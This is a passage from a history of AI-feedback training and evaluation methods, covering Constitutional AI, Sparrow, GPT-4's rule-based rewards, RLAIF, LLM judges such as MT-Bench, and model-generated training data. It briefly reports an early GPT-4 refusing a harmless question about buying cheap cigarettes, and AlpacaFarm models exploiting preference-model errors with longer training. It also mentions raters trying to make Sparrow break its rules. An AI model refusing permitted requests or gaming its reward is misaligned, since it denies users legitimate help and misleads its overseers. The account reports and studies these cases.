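This affects how much credit alignment research deserves, because the critique step is the part of Constitutional AI that most resembles earlier self-critique research. OpenAI's experiments with rewriting summaries had already raised doubts about whether critiques were worth generating. If large models don't need them, a company that had never heard of self-critique could have reached similar revisions by telling a helpful model to remove anything harmful. It would still have needed a model that follows instructions, which Anthropic got from RLHF.

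The researchers compared revised answers, though, and didn't train a second assistant on the uncritiqued ones to see whether it turned out differently. The experiment also can't show where Anthropic got the idea, since a team may adopt a step from earlier work and only later find out that it wasn't needed. On this evidence, earlier work should get little counterfactual credit for the finished assistant, whether or not Anthropic took the idea from it.

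Written reasoning helped more in the comparison stage, where chain of thought made the large models substantially better at picking the less harmful answer. Arguing about which of two answers is worse is similar to writing a critique, but Bai and colleagues attribute the technique to work on chain of thought, largely by Google researchers who wanted models to do better at arithmetic and logic puzzles. Bai and colleagues took the phrase "Let's think step-by-step" from a 2022 paper by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues.

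### What the paper shows about its origins

Bai and colleagues give four motives, in this order: to "scale supervision" by having AI systems help supervise other AI systems, to get rid of evasive answers, to make the principles behind the assistant's behaviour more transparent, and to save time by not collecting new human labels whenever the goals change.

The paper's first reason for scaling supervision is efficiency, so its decision to put supervision first is weaker evidence that oversight research shaped the project than it might seem. The second reason concerns AI systems that exceed human abilities, and the researchers say it holds only if the supervising model improves along with the system it supervises and stays aligned with its developers' goals. Their experiments test neither condition, because ordinary crowdworkers could judge the answers. The researchers also worry that automation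 could obscure how decisions get made, and that developers might deploy models that few people have seen in action.

The paper's contribution statement credits Jared Kaplan with coming up with the main ideas and running some of the first experiments. Yuntao Bai developed the method further and did most of the later work, and Amanda Askell helped design the early experiments. The statement also lists other staff whose conversations shaped the ideas, including Dario Amodei, who had co-written both the debate and amplification proposals in 2018, and Ethan Perez, who had co-written the paper on training models with written human feedback. The paper thanks Paul Christiano, the only other person who co-wrote both proposals, for discussions.

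Given the people involved, a link between Constitutional AI and oversight research is hard to deny. Someone who had worked on debate and amplification took part in the conversations that led to Constitutional AI. It is still unclear whether he contributed a procedure or only a reason to develop one.

The paper's citations suggest that Constitutional AI came mostly from earlier work on RLHF. Bai and colleagues describe their method as an extension of RLHF and a follow-up to Anthropic's two earlier papers on assistants. Their related-work section cites debate and amplification as proposals for scaling supervision, but neither includes anything like drawing a principle, revising a response to fit it and fine-tuning on the revision. For similar uses of critique, they cite Zhao and colleagues' study of ethical advice and OpenAI's work on models that write critiques. They also cite language-processing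 research on models that learn from their own output or from users' complaints, including Google's work on self-improvement.

So the procedure descends most clearly from RLHF. It is still connected to alignment research, because the 2017 paper that Bai and colleagues cite for RLHF was by Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and three others. There isn't enough evidence to say that Constitutional AI came directly from debate.

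### Sparrow and the idea of written rules

Google-owned DeepMind trained a research chatbot, Sparrow, on written rules before Anthropic trained one this way. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., September 2022) described the work. The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", drawing on published lists of harms and advice from a lawyer.

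A human rater saw one of Sparrow's rules, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers trained a classifier on these records to estimate $r(x,y)$, the probability that Sparrow broke rule $y$ somewhere in dialogue $x$. The classifier takes the rule as text and outputs "Yes" or "No", so one model can handle all the rules. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the average rule score with a preference model's score and some automatic checks.

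Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The rules made little difference to stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because they had collected less data on these subjects, to protect the raters' wellbeing. Constitutional AI avoids that difficulty because nobody has to read abuse to label it.

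Sparrow was therefore the earlier of the two to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning on a list of written rules, but it relied on human examples of each violation to apply them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their principles have "some commonality" with Sparrow's rules, and that DeepMind designed its rules more carefully. Maja Trebacz, one of Sparrow's lead authors, commented on their draft. None of this shows that Anthropic took the idea from DeepMind, and Trebacz's comments came after the draft was written.

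Glaese and colleagues say that Sparrow's rules resemble the safety objectives for LaMDA, a Google chatbot from earlier in 2022. Google had also collected labels for individual rules, but didn't use them separately in training. Sparrow is also connected to oversight research. The paper's last-listed author, Geoffrey Irving, was the first author of the debate proposal, and the paper names debate as a way to help raters in future.

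### Rule-based rewards in GPT-4

OpenAI combined written rules with a model's judgement in a commercial product. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published in March of that year, describes "rule-based reward models". Despite the name, these are GPT-4 itself, prompted to classify an answer and given no solved examples. GPT-4 receives the answer to be judged, a rubric written by people, and sometimes the user's prompt. The rubric might offer four categories:

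- a refusal in the style OpenAI wants
- a refusal in the wrong style, for example a rambling one
- an answer with forbidden content
- a safe answer that doesn't refuse

OpenAI then added a reward during RLHF that depended on the category. The assistant earned it by refusing harmful requests in the proper way and by not refusing requests known to be safe. An early version of GPT-4 had declined to say where to buy cheap cigarettes, while the later one suggested petrol stations and duty-free shops. Anthropic had much the same problem with evasiveness but addressed it differently. It used a model's verdicts to train a preference model on pairs of answers, whereas OpenAI classified single answers and used the result as part of the reward.

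OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure covers all of OpenAI's safety work on the model, which included rule-based rewards, new training prompts and advice from more than 50 outside experts, so it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

The main text says that the technique is "related to" Sparrow and to a 2022 DeepMind paper by Perez and others in which one language model writes questions to provoke another. That passage doesn't mention Constitutional AI, but the system card, a safety document appended to the report, cites both Constitutional AI and Sparrow. OpenAI therefore knew of Anthropic's method by the time it published, but "related to" fits either borrowing or independent invention. The dates don't help much, because OpenAI was already testing a version of GPT-4 on 16 December 2022 and could have settled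 on rule-based rewards before or after reading Anthropic's paper.

The staff list is firmer evidence that alignment researchers were involved. Leike co-led alignment for GPT-4 and is listed among the people who worked on refusals. The report also cites OpenAI's 2022 statement of its approach to alignment research, which Leike wrote with two colleagues, when it introduces its "model-assisted safety pipeline". People who worked on oversight therefore helped put the technique into a product, whether or not it came from Anthropic. OpenAI later split its rubrics into small yes-or-no statements, as *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes.

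### Google's test of AI labels against human ones

None of these projects had isolated the effect of replacing human labels with a model's. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, September 2023), the first version of the Google paper later called *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, isolated it for summaries of Reddit posts.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" took about 92,000 pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labellers had already compared, and had the large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. It trained one preference model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. Each preference model then supplied the reward for training a separate summariser built on the smallest PaLM 2, so the two summarisers differed only in whether humans or an AI had labelled the pairs.

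Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When evaluators compared RLAIF and RLHF summaries directly, they preferred each 50% of the time. Both models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and evaluators tend to prefer longer summaries, but both still had an advantage after a correction for length. The 1,200 ratings may have been too few to detect a small difference between RLAIF and RLHF, but the even split makes a large one unlikely.

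The paper also reports that PaLM 2's labels agreed with human preferences 78% of the time, and the later version compares this with an estimate that human labellers agree with one another 73–77% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because Lee and colleagues measured the 78% on pairs where the human labeller had been fairly confident, which were presumably easier. Agreement depended heavily on model size, and the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Solved examples in the prompt, which Anthropic had relied on, generally made the summary labels worse, and using eight of them cut agreement to below 70%.

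AI feedback can improve a model without a stronger teacher, at least on tasks as easy to judge as summarisation and helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their small summariser might simply have been learning from a much bigger model, as in distillation. In the later version of their paper, they used a labeller of the same size as the summariser, and evaluators still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time. They also tested the direct method, which uses no preference model and which the first version had mentioned only as a more computationally demanding alternative. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the same-size RLAIF summaries 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the researchers used the same model as labeller and as starting point, and the trained assistant beat its baseline 66% of the time.

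Lee and colleagues are unusually clear about where they got the idea. They write that Bai and colleagues were the first to use AI preferences to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, and present their own work as the comparison Anthropic hadn't made. This is good evidence that Anthropic used the method first and that Google's work drew on it. Google's researchers had a different purpose, however, which was to remove the "key bottleneck" of collecting human labels. As evidence that models could do the labeling, they cited studies in which ChatGPT and GPT-3 annotated text as well as paid workers. They cite several other groups for the more general idea of taking rewards from language models, so the origin of the direct method is less certain than that of RLAIF.

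Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise says that AI feedback "started with pairwise preferences", and treats Constitutional AI as one way of using them. This account fits what Google took from Anthropic, but it leaves out OpenAI's critic models, which were giving written feedback on summaries six months before Constitutional AI.

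## Language models as judges of chatbots

While Anthropic and Google were using models' comparisons as training data, researchers who built and tested chatbots started using the same kind of comparison to evaluate them. They had no good automatic way to grade open-ended answers, and human graders were slow.

### The trouble with counting words

For about two decades, researchers had mostly graded machine-written text by how closely it resembled a reference answer written by a person. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries, also counts shared words and phrases.

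Metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "Take the 9:15 train from Leeds and change at York", an answer that replaces York with Hull shares nine of the ten words but sends the traveller to the wrong city. "Catch the quarter-past-nine service, then switch trains in York" is correct but shares only two. Two excellent answers to a request like "write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii" might have hardly a phrase in common, so Zheng and colleagues considered these metrics useless for chatbots.

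Multiple-choice exams avoid that problem, but they barely measure what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. LLaMA-13B, a plain text predictor from Meta, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that Zheng and colleagues made from LLaMA-13B, scored 52.1. On the group's conversation test, which is scored out of 10, LLaMA-13B got 2.61 and Vicuna-13B got 6.39.

Paying people to grade conversations is expensive. Dubois and colleagues at Stanford paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's answers with a baseline's on 805 instructions. At that price, a developer choosing among 20 versions of a model would spend nearly $5,000, and would pay again after the next change.

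### From learned metrics to prompted judges

Evaluation researchers first tried to improve on word-overlap metrics with small neural networks. BERTScore (2019) represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, so "catch" can partly match "take", but it still needs a reference text. BARTScore (2021) measures the probability that a language model called BART assigns to the text. UniEval (2022) uses another model, T5, to answer questions about the text, such as whether a summary is coherent. In early 2023, GPTScore extended the probability approach to GPT-3 and similar models, on the assumption that they assign higher probability to good text than to bad text.

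On 29 March 2023, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, published a more direct approach. They worked at Microsoft, and they had GPT-4 grade text by filling in a form:

1. The researchers describe the task and define a criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5.
2. The model writes its own instructions for applying the criterion. For coherence, these include finding the article's main points and checking that the summary presents them in a logical order.
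3. The model reads the instructions, the article and the summary, and gives a score.

Models tended to give many texts the same whole-number score, often a 3, which hid small differences. To capture these, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so they ran it 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. For example, ten 2s, eight 3s and two 4s would give a score of 2.6. Google's researchers later used the same kind of average as the reward in direct RLAIF, but the step is too obvious to show that they borrowed it from Liu and colleagues.

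The researchers tested the metrics on news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table shows each metric's average rank correlation with those ratings. A correlation of 1 means the metric ranked the summaries exactly as people did, and 0 means no relationship.

| Metric | Basis of the score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Two-word phrases shared with a reference | 0.205 |
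| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to a reference | 0.225 |
| BARTScore | Probability according to BART | 0.385 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | The model's answers on the form | 0.401 |
| GPTScore | Probability according to GPT-3.5 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | T5's answers to questions about quality | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | The model's answers on the form | 0.514 |

With GPT-3.5, the form-filling method did slightly worse than GPTScore and clearly worse than UniEval, which uses a much smaller model. It beat both only with GPT-4. This fits Lambert's view that LLM judging had to wait for GPT-4. However, on a second benchmark, of conversational replies, GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4.

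G-Eval came out of research on text metrics. Liu and colleagues present it as an improvement on GPTScore and similar methods, and cite InstructGPT only to illustrate how good machine-written text had become. They did warn that a metric like theirs might favour text written by models, and that this bias could reinforce itself if developers used the metric as a reward in training.

### Vicuna's home-made exam

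On 30 March 2023, one day after G-Eval appeared, the Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and their advisers at five universities, announced their chatbot, Vicuna, in a blog post. They had fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training cost around $300. The team wanted to know how Vicuna compared with commercial chatbots.

Vicuna's developers had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, including role-play, coding and rough estimation, and picked ten from each. GPT-4 then compared Vicuna's answer to each question with another chatbot's and gave each answer a score out of 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT 693. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, which is the basis for the phrase "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of the blog post announcing Vicuna. The footnote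 for the asterisk describes the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

The note was fair, because Vicuna's total depended on which chatbot it was compared with. It scored 638 against ChatGPT and 704 against Alpaca, a weaker chatbot from Stanford. A ratio of two such totals therefore doesn't measure how much of ChatGPT's quality Vicuna has. The team also noticed that GPT-4 was bad at judging answers to coding and math questions.

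According to the post, the team tried this because the test questions Stanford had used for Alpaca had become too easy for people to see differences between good chatbots, and they were curious whether GPT-4 was now good enough to take over the grading. They name no earlier work as the source of the idea. Microsoft's researchers had published a GPT-4 grader the day before, so neither group can have got the idea from the other's publication. Both groups had just gained access to a much better model and wanted to evaluate text.

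### MT-Bench and its human graders

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues, many of them from the Vicuna team, expanded the blog post into a study and named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". They wrote 80 new questions themselves, each with a follow-up, and called the set MT-Bench. In one, the chatbot writes a blog post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

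Six models answered the questions, from LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better answer in each pair, and collected about 3,000 votes. They sampled another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website they ran where anyone can ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better reply.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" calculates agreement between judges in two ways. The first counts every vote, including ties, and records a tie for GPT-4 if its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The second counts only comparisons in which both judges picked a winner. Suppose a person judges three pairs of answers as A, tie and B, while GPT-4 judges them as A, B and tie. By the first calculation, they agree on one pair in three. By the second, only the first pair counts, so their agreement is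 100%.

| First question of each conversation | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |

On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when ties were counted and 85% when they were excluded. Two people agreed with each other 67% and 82% of the time, respectively. The often-quoted figures of 85% and 81% exclude ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4's and people's judgments. The published percentages and counts imply that when either GPT-4 or the person called a tie, the other did too only about a third of the time.

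Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties, and GPT-4 87%. With ties included, agreement fell to 54% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for GPT-4. The gap widened largely because GPT-3.5 changed its verdict more often when the answers swapped places.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another, but that doesn't make it the better judge, because a judge can beat the human figure by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a model that votes A agrees with two of the three people. To estimate the highest score such a judge could get, the researchers compared individual votes with the majority vote. For the first questions, this ceiling was 90% without ties and 81%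 with them. GPT-4 came close to the first figure but fell well below the second.

Agreement also depended on how evenly matched the chatbots were. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were close in quality and nearly always when they were very unequal. Zheng and colleagues caution that GPT-4 favors longer answers and whichever answer comes first. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna trained on only 3,000 conversations scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, against 2.74 for the LLaMA model it started from, while its MMLU score rose by just two points. They conclude that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

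One smaller experiment by Zheng and colleagues came close to methods from alignment research. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Labellers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, an idea similar to one Saunders and colleagues had set out to test at OpenAI a year earlier. But unlike OpenAI's study, MT-Bench had no planted errors to check the labellers against, so some may have been persuaded to change a correct vote.

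In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to predict whether a person would choose answer A, answer B or a tie. The fine-tuned model agreed with people 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded. It is similar to the preference model in RLHF, except that it reads both answers together instead of scoring each separately.

### What the reference list can show

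The revised version of Zheng and colleagues' paper has 52 references. The researchers cite InstructGPT and Anthropic's April 2022 paper on RLHF as examples of how developers make chatbots, and as evidence that human preferences are expensive to collect. They cite the Anthropic paper again when they say that honesty and harmlessness matter in an assistant. They don't cite Constitutional AI, OpenAI's summary critics, or any of the 2018 proposals for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling.

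RLHF clearly helped create the problem that "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" addresses. It had produced chatbots that people strongly preferred to plain text predictors, but the usual benchmarks couldn't detect the improvement. The paper also gives RLHF as one reason to expect a model like GPT-4 to judge as people do, since RLHF had trained it on human preferences.

The missing citations are weak evidence that Constitutional AI had no influence, because the list also leaves out G-Eval, GPTScore and BERTScore, which are on the paper's own subject. Zheng and colleagues evidently didn't try to list every predecessor. The ten other works they credit with trying LLM judging come mostly from people building chatbots. Six are about training chatbots, including AlpacaFarm and a paper on fine-tuning with less memory. The other four include Evals, OpenAI's open-source testing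 framework, and a May 2023 paper in which Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee asked whether language models could replace human evaluators. Zheng and colleagues also cite two early 2023 studies of ChatGPT labelling text, one of them about hate speech, for the more general idea that models can replace human annotators.

Stronger evidence comes from a passage on the paper's limitations, where Zheng and colleagues write that their study "largely neglects safety" and that they expect similar methods to work for judging honesty and harmlessness if someone changes the prompt. Anthropic had published nearly that experiment six months earlier, when Bai and colleagues had models pick the more harmless of two answers. Zheng and colleagues probably would not have described this as a future possibility if they had adapted their judge from Constitutional AI.

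Anthropic's work could still have influenced chatbot builders through conversation, or through other people's work that did draw on it. But no such influence is needed to explain why they tried GPT-4 as a grader. The record shows that they needed one and that GPT-4 had just come out.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used prompted models to judge paired answers before Vicuna and MT-Bench did, though being first doesn't show that the later work drew on theirs. They tested the models on 438 comparisons but didn't use them to rank competing chatbots. Zheng and colleagues can claim the first systematic study of language models as judges of chatbots, with a public test and thousands of human votes to check the judges against.

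### AlpacaFarm and the closest link to Anthropic

Dubois and colleagues published AlpacaFarm in May 2023, between the Vicuna post and MT-Bench. In the version they revised after MT-Bench appeared, they cite Constitutional AI as an example of comparing models' answers in pairs, and discuss it as earlier work that replaced human feedback with feedback from a model.

Dubois and colleagues also explain that Anthropic wanted AI feedback to produce a better assistant, while they meant AlpacaFarm to be a cheap simulator. Researchers could compare training methods using AI labels, then pay for human labels only once, for the best method. The simulator therefore had to reproduce the faults of human labelling as well as its verdicts, which is why it used 13 simulated annotators and flipped some of their labels.

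When the researchers trained a model for longer on human labels, its answers improved and then got worse as it learned to exploit errors in the preference model. Adding the flips helped the simulated labels reproduce this rise and fall. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt didn't reproduce it, so a researcher relying on them would have concluded that more training always helped.

AlpacaFarm's simulation ranked models and training methods almost exactly as human labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Without the flips, its simulated annotators matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person. These figures aren't directly comparable with MT-Bench's 85%. AlpacaFarm's human annotators couldn't declare a tie, so its figures include close calls that the MT-Bench figure would leave out.

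The noise made AlpacaFarm a poor source of training data for a finished chatbot. When human evaluators compared models with an older OpenAI model, the one trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, about the same as before reinforcement learning (44%). The model won 50% of the time when trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% when trained on human labels.

Dubois and colleagues say AlpacaFarm's evaluation method uses "the same underlying ideas" as a group of papers that includes G-Eval, Chiang and Lee's study, and a December 2022 Anthropic paper on tests written by language models. They cite OpenAI's summary critics only as an example of feedback in words, which they didn't use. AlpacaFarm therefore drew on both text evaluation and alignment research, though Dubois and colleagues don't say where they first got the idea of a simulated annotator. Open Philanthropy,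 a foundation that has funded much AI safety research, helped pay for AlpacaFarm's data collection.

Zheng and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, so Anthropic's work may have influenced MT-Bench indirectly. The dates limit how much this can explain, because the Vicuna team had published GPT-4's grades two months before AlpacaFarm came out. Ideas could have passed between the teams earlier through personal contact, since the Vicuna post thanks Xuechen Li and Tianyi Zhang of Stanford's Alpaca team, both lead authors on AlpacaFarm, for discussion and feedback. Neither publication says whether they discussed judging, or who suggested what to whom.

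### Whom later researchers credit

Later researchers who use LLM judges tend to trace them to MT-Bench and G-Eval. For example, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), which tests two small judges against human ratings, begins its history of LLM judging with G-Eval and Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench paper. It describes AlpacaFarm as a way to simulate human preferences and doesn't mention Constitutional AI.

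*Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) is a clearer example of a method taken from earlier research. The researchers had GPT-4 score AI therapists for empathy, logical coherence and guidance. They say they built on the work of Zheng and colleagues, whom they credit with showing that GPT-4's judgments agree with people's and with releasing the judging prompt and code. Publishing the prompt probably did a lot to spread the method.

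Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call LLM judging "a standard practice" and likewise cite Zheng and colleagues on its agreement with people. But they credit Lee and others (2024) for running each pair in both orders and averaging the results. That paper appears to be the published version of Google's RLAIF study. If so, this part of their method came from work on training, by Google researchers who had in turn credited Anthropic.

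They also found that judges often did worse when they reasoned in writing before scoring. Written reasoning pushed the judge's probabilities towards a single answer, which discarded information about close calls. Bai and colleagues had found the same problem with their feedback model in 2022.

These three papers fit the earlier evidence that LLM judging reached most evaluators through people testing chatbots. But three papers are too few to represent the field, and researchers often cite the best-known paper on a method instead of the one they learned it from.

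## Training data written by language models

In RLHF, LLM judges and AI labellers can compare answers in place of people, but someone still has to write the tasks and answers. By the end of 2022, several groups were using models for that too, mostly to save money. Wang and colleagues, who developed Self-Instruct, also thought that people asked to invent tasks tended to suggest the standard ones from language-processing research.

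### Older ways of making training data

Wang and colleagues relate their method, Self-Instruct, to data augmentation, self-training and distillation. In data augmentation, researchers enlarge a dataset by adding altered examples, such as reworded ones. In self-training, a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. Both usually serve one task, whereas Self-Instruct also generates the tasks.

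Distillation trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced in 2015, as Lambert explains, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "dog" a 70% chance of being the next word and "puppy" 25% (invented numbers), the student learns both figures. To match the teacher on whole answers, the student would have to minimise

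$$-\sum_u q(u)\log p(u)$$

where $q(u)$ and $p(u)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to answer $u$. Nobody can add this up over every possible answer. In 2016, Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single answer $\hat{u}$ that the teacher considers likely, which leaves $-\log p(\hat{u})$. That is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on a piece of text, so training on a stronger model's answers is a simple kind of distillation. In Self-Instruct, the teacher and student are the same model.

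Schick and Schütze (2021), in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, used GPT-2 to produce pairs of sentences labelled by similarity, which researchers usually paid crowdworkers to do. They gave the model a sentence such as "A man is playing a flute" and asked for one that meant the same, one that was somewhat similar, or one on a completely different topic. Each request specified a degree of similarity, which they then used as the pair's label. A small model trained on these pairs beat models trained on hundreds of thousands of human-labelled pairs on four of six related tests, though not on a seventh.

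The data was still poor. Only 47% of the pairs meant to match in meaning actually did, and GPT-2 paraphrased "A man is playing the cello" as "The cello is playing the man." To keep the three kinds of pair distinct, Schick and Schütze reused self-debiasing, a technique they had published a month earlier for making text less offensive. Without it, the trained model's average score on five tests fell from 76.1 to 65.5. They describe the borrowing in their methods section, so this is a clear case of one language-processing paper building on another.

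Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own worked solutions:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then reasons its way through thousands of questions with known answers.
2. The researchers keep its reasoning wherever it reaches the correct answer.
3. Where it fails, they tell it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They keep this too, without the hint, if the model ends up at the right answer.
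4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and start again with the improved model.

On a test of common sense with five options per question, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with STaR scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned to answer directly. STaR needs no AI judge because it checks the model's answers against an answer key, although bad reasoning can still pass this check when the model guesses correctly. Zelikman and colleagues name Expert Iteration, a reinforcement learning technique, as an inspiration.

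*EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main baseline, but warns that the method often makes a model's confidence less reliable. Later researchers also applied STaR to AI judging. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists a successor that trains a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions, and *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the STaR loop as background to its work on reward models.

Wang and colleagues cite STaR and Schick and Schütze partly to explain how Self-Instruct differs from them, so their related-work section shows which research they considered close to their own, not necessarily what they learned from. The section includes one method from the history of self-critique, the trained corrector from Welleck's group, and a Google paper on models that improve themselves, a line of work that *Constitutional AI* also cites.

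### How Self-Instruct works

Self-Instruct starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people, each with one worked example. It then repeats these steps:

1. GPT-3 reads a numbered list of eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and continues the list. The first round has only human tasks to draw on.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a few fixed answers, such as "Detect if the Reddit thread contains hate speech."
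3. For most tasks, it writes an input and then the answer. For classification tasks, it picks the answer first and writes an input to fit. Otherwise it tended to favour one answer, for example by writing mostly correct sentences for a task about spotting grammatical errors.
4. A filter discards any new task too similar to one already in the pool, along with tasks that mention things like images, which GPT-3 can't process. The survivors join the pool.

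The filter measures similarity with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, for texts of $m$ and $n$ words that share $\ell$ such words, it is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

A new task must have a similarity score below 0.7 with every existing task. Suppose "Write a poem about the sea" is already in the set. "Write a short poem about the sea" shares six words with it and scores 12/13, or 0.92, so the filter rejects it. "Write a letter to the bank" shares only "write", "a" and "the" and scores 0.5, so the filter accepts it.

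The pool eventually grew to 52,445 instructions, at a cost of about $600. The filter checks whether a task is new, but no step checks whether its answer is right. One of the researchers checked a sample and found that 54% of the examples were sound throughout. Answers were the weakest part. While 92% of the examples had a valid task and 79% had a suitable input, only 58% had an acceptable answer.

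### How much the generated data helped

Training on this data raised GPT-3's score on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language-processing tasks, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8.

The 33-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because some of it probably came from learning to give an answer and then stop. The benchmark uses ROUGE-L to compare each answer with a reference, which lowers the score for extra text, and plain GPT-3 often rambled. T5, a much smaller plain text predictor, scored 25.7.

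In a second, more convincing test, Wang and colleagues wrote 252 new instructions of the kind users might give, such as requests for help with emails, and rated the models' answers themselves. GPT-3 trained on data it had generated gave acceptable answers nearly as often as the early InstructGPT, with a gap of 5%. It clearly beat versions of GPT-3 trained on public datasets that people had assembled. Later InstructGPT models did better than both.

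Adding more generated data helped little beyond about 16,000 instructions, but improving the answers did help. When the researchers had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite every answer and trained GPT-3 on the result, it did 10% better than with the original answers. They call this distillation. The improvement suggests that GPT-3 was good enough at inventing tasks, and that the quality of its answers limited the method.

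### Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, developed a similar method in parallel at Tel Aviv University and Meta. They showed a model three tasks, asked it to write a fourth, and then had it answer the new task in a separate step. They say Schick and Schütze's dataset was one of their inspirations, and Schick is one of the paper's four authors. The method's origin in earlier language-processing research is therefore much more certain than Self-Instruct's.

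In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues simplified Self-Instruct in *Alpaca* and used a stronger model to write the data. They say they built on Self-Instruct and reused its 175 starting tasks, and they thank its developers and OpenAI.

| | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the data | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model | text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model |
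| Tasks written by people | 175 | 15 | 175 |
| Size | 52,445 instructions | 68,478 examples, or 240,670 with rewordings | 52,000 examples |
| Cost of the data | About $600 | 1–2 cents per example | Under $500 |
| Model trained on it | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | T5 (11 billion) | LLaMA (7 billion) |

Honovich and colleagues judged 56.5% of a sample of their examples correct, about the same as for Self-Instruct. They then trained one T5 model on 64,000 of their generated examples and another on 64,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, which people had written. The model trained on human-written data scored higher on Super-NaturalInstructions' own benchmark, 54.0 to 51.9, but lower on a test of basic language abilities, 34.6 to 42.0. Adding the rewordings to the generated data raised its score on that test to 50.7.

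They also tested which part of the work needs a good model. They trained T5 on 2,000 examples at a time and scored it on human-written tasks:

- When text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, T5 scored 48.7.
- When plain GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 the answers, it scored 44.2.
- When plain GPT-3 wrote both, it scored 4.1.

The last result seems to contradict Self-Instruct, which got useful answers out of plain GPT-3, but the two teams used the model differently. Honovich and colleagues asked for each answer without showing GPT-3 any solved examples, and the answers often started correctly and then strayed from the task. Wang and colleagues showed it solved examples and cut off its output when it started another task. So self-instruction didn't strictly require a model already trained to follow instructions, though such a model made the process easier and the data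 better.

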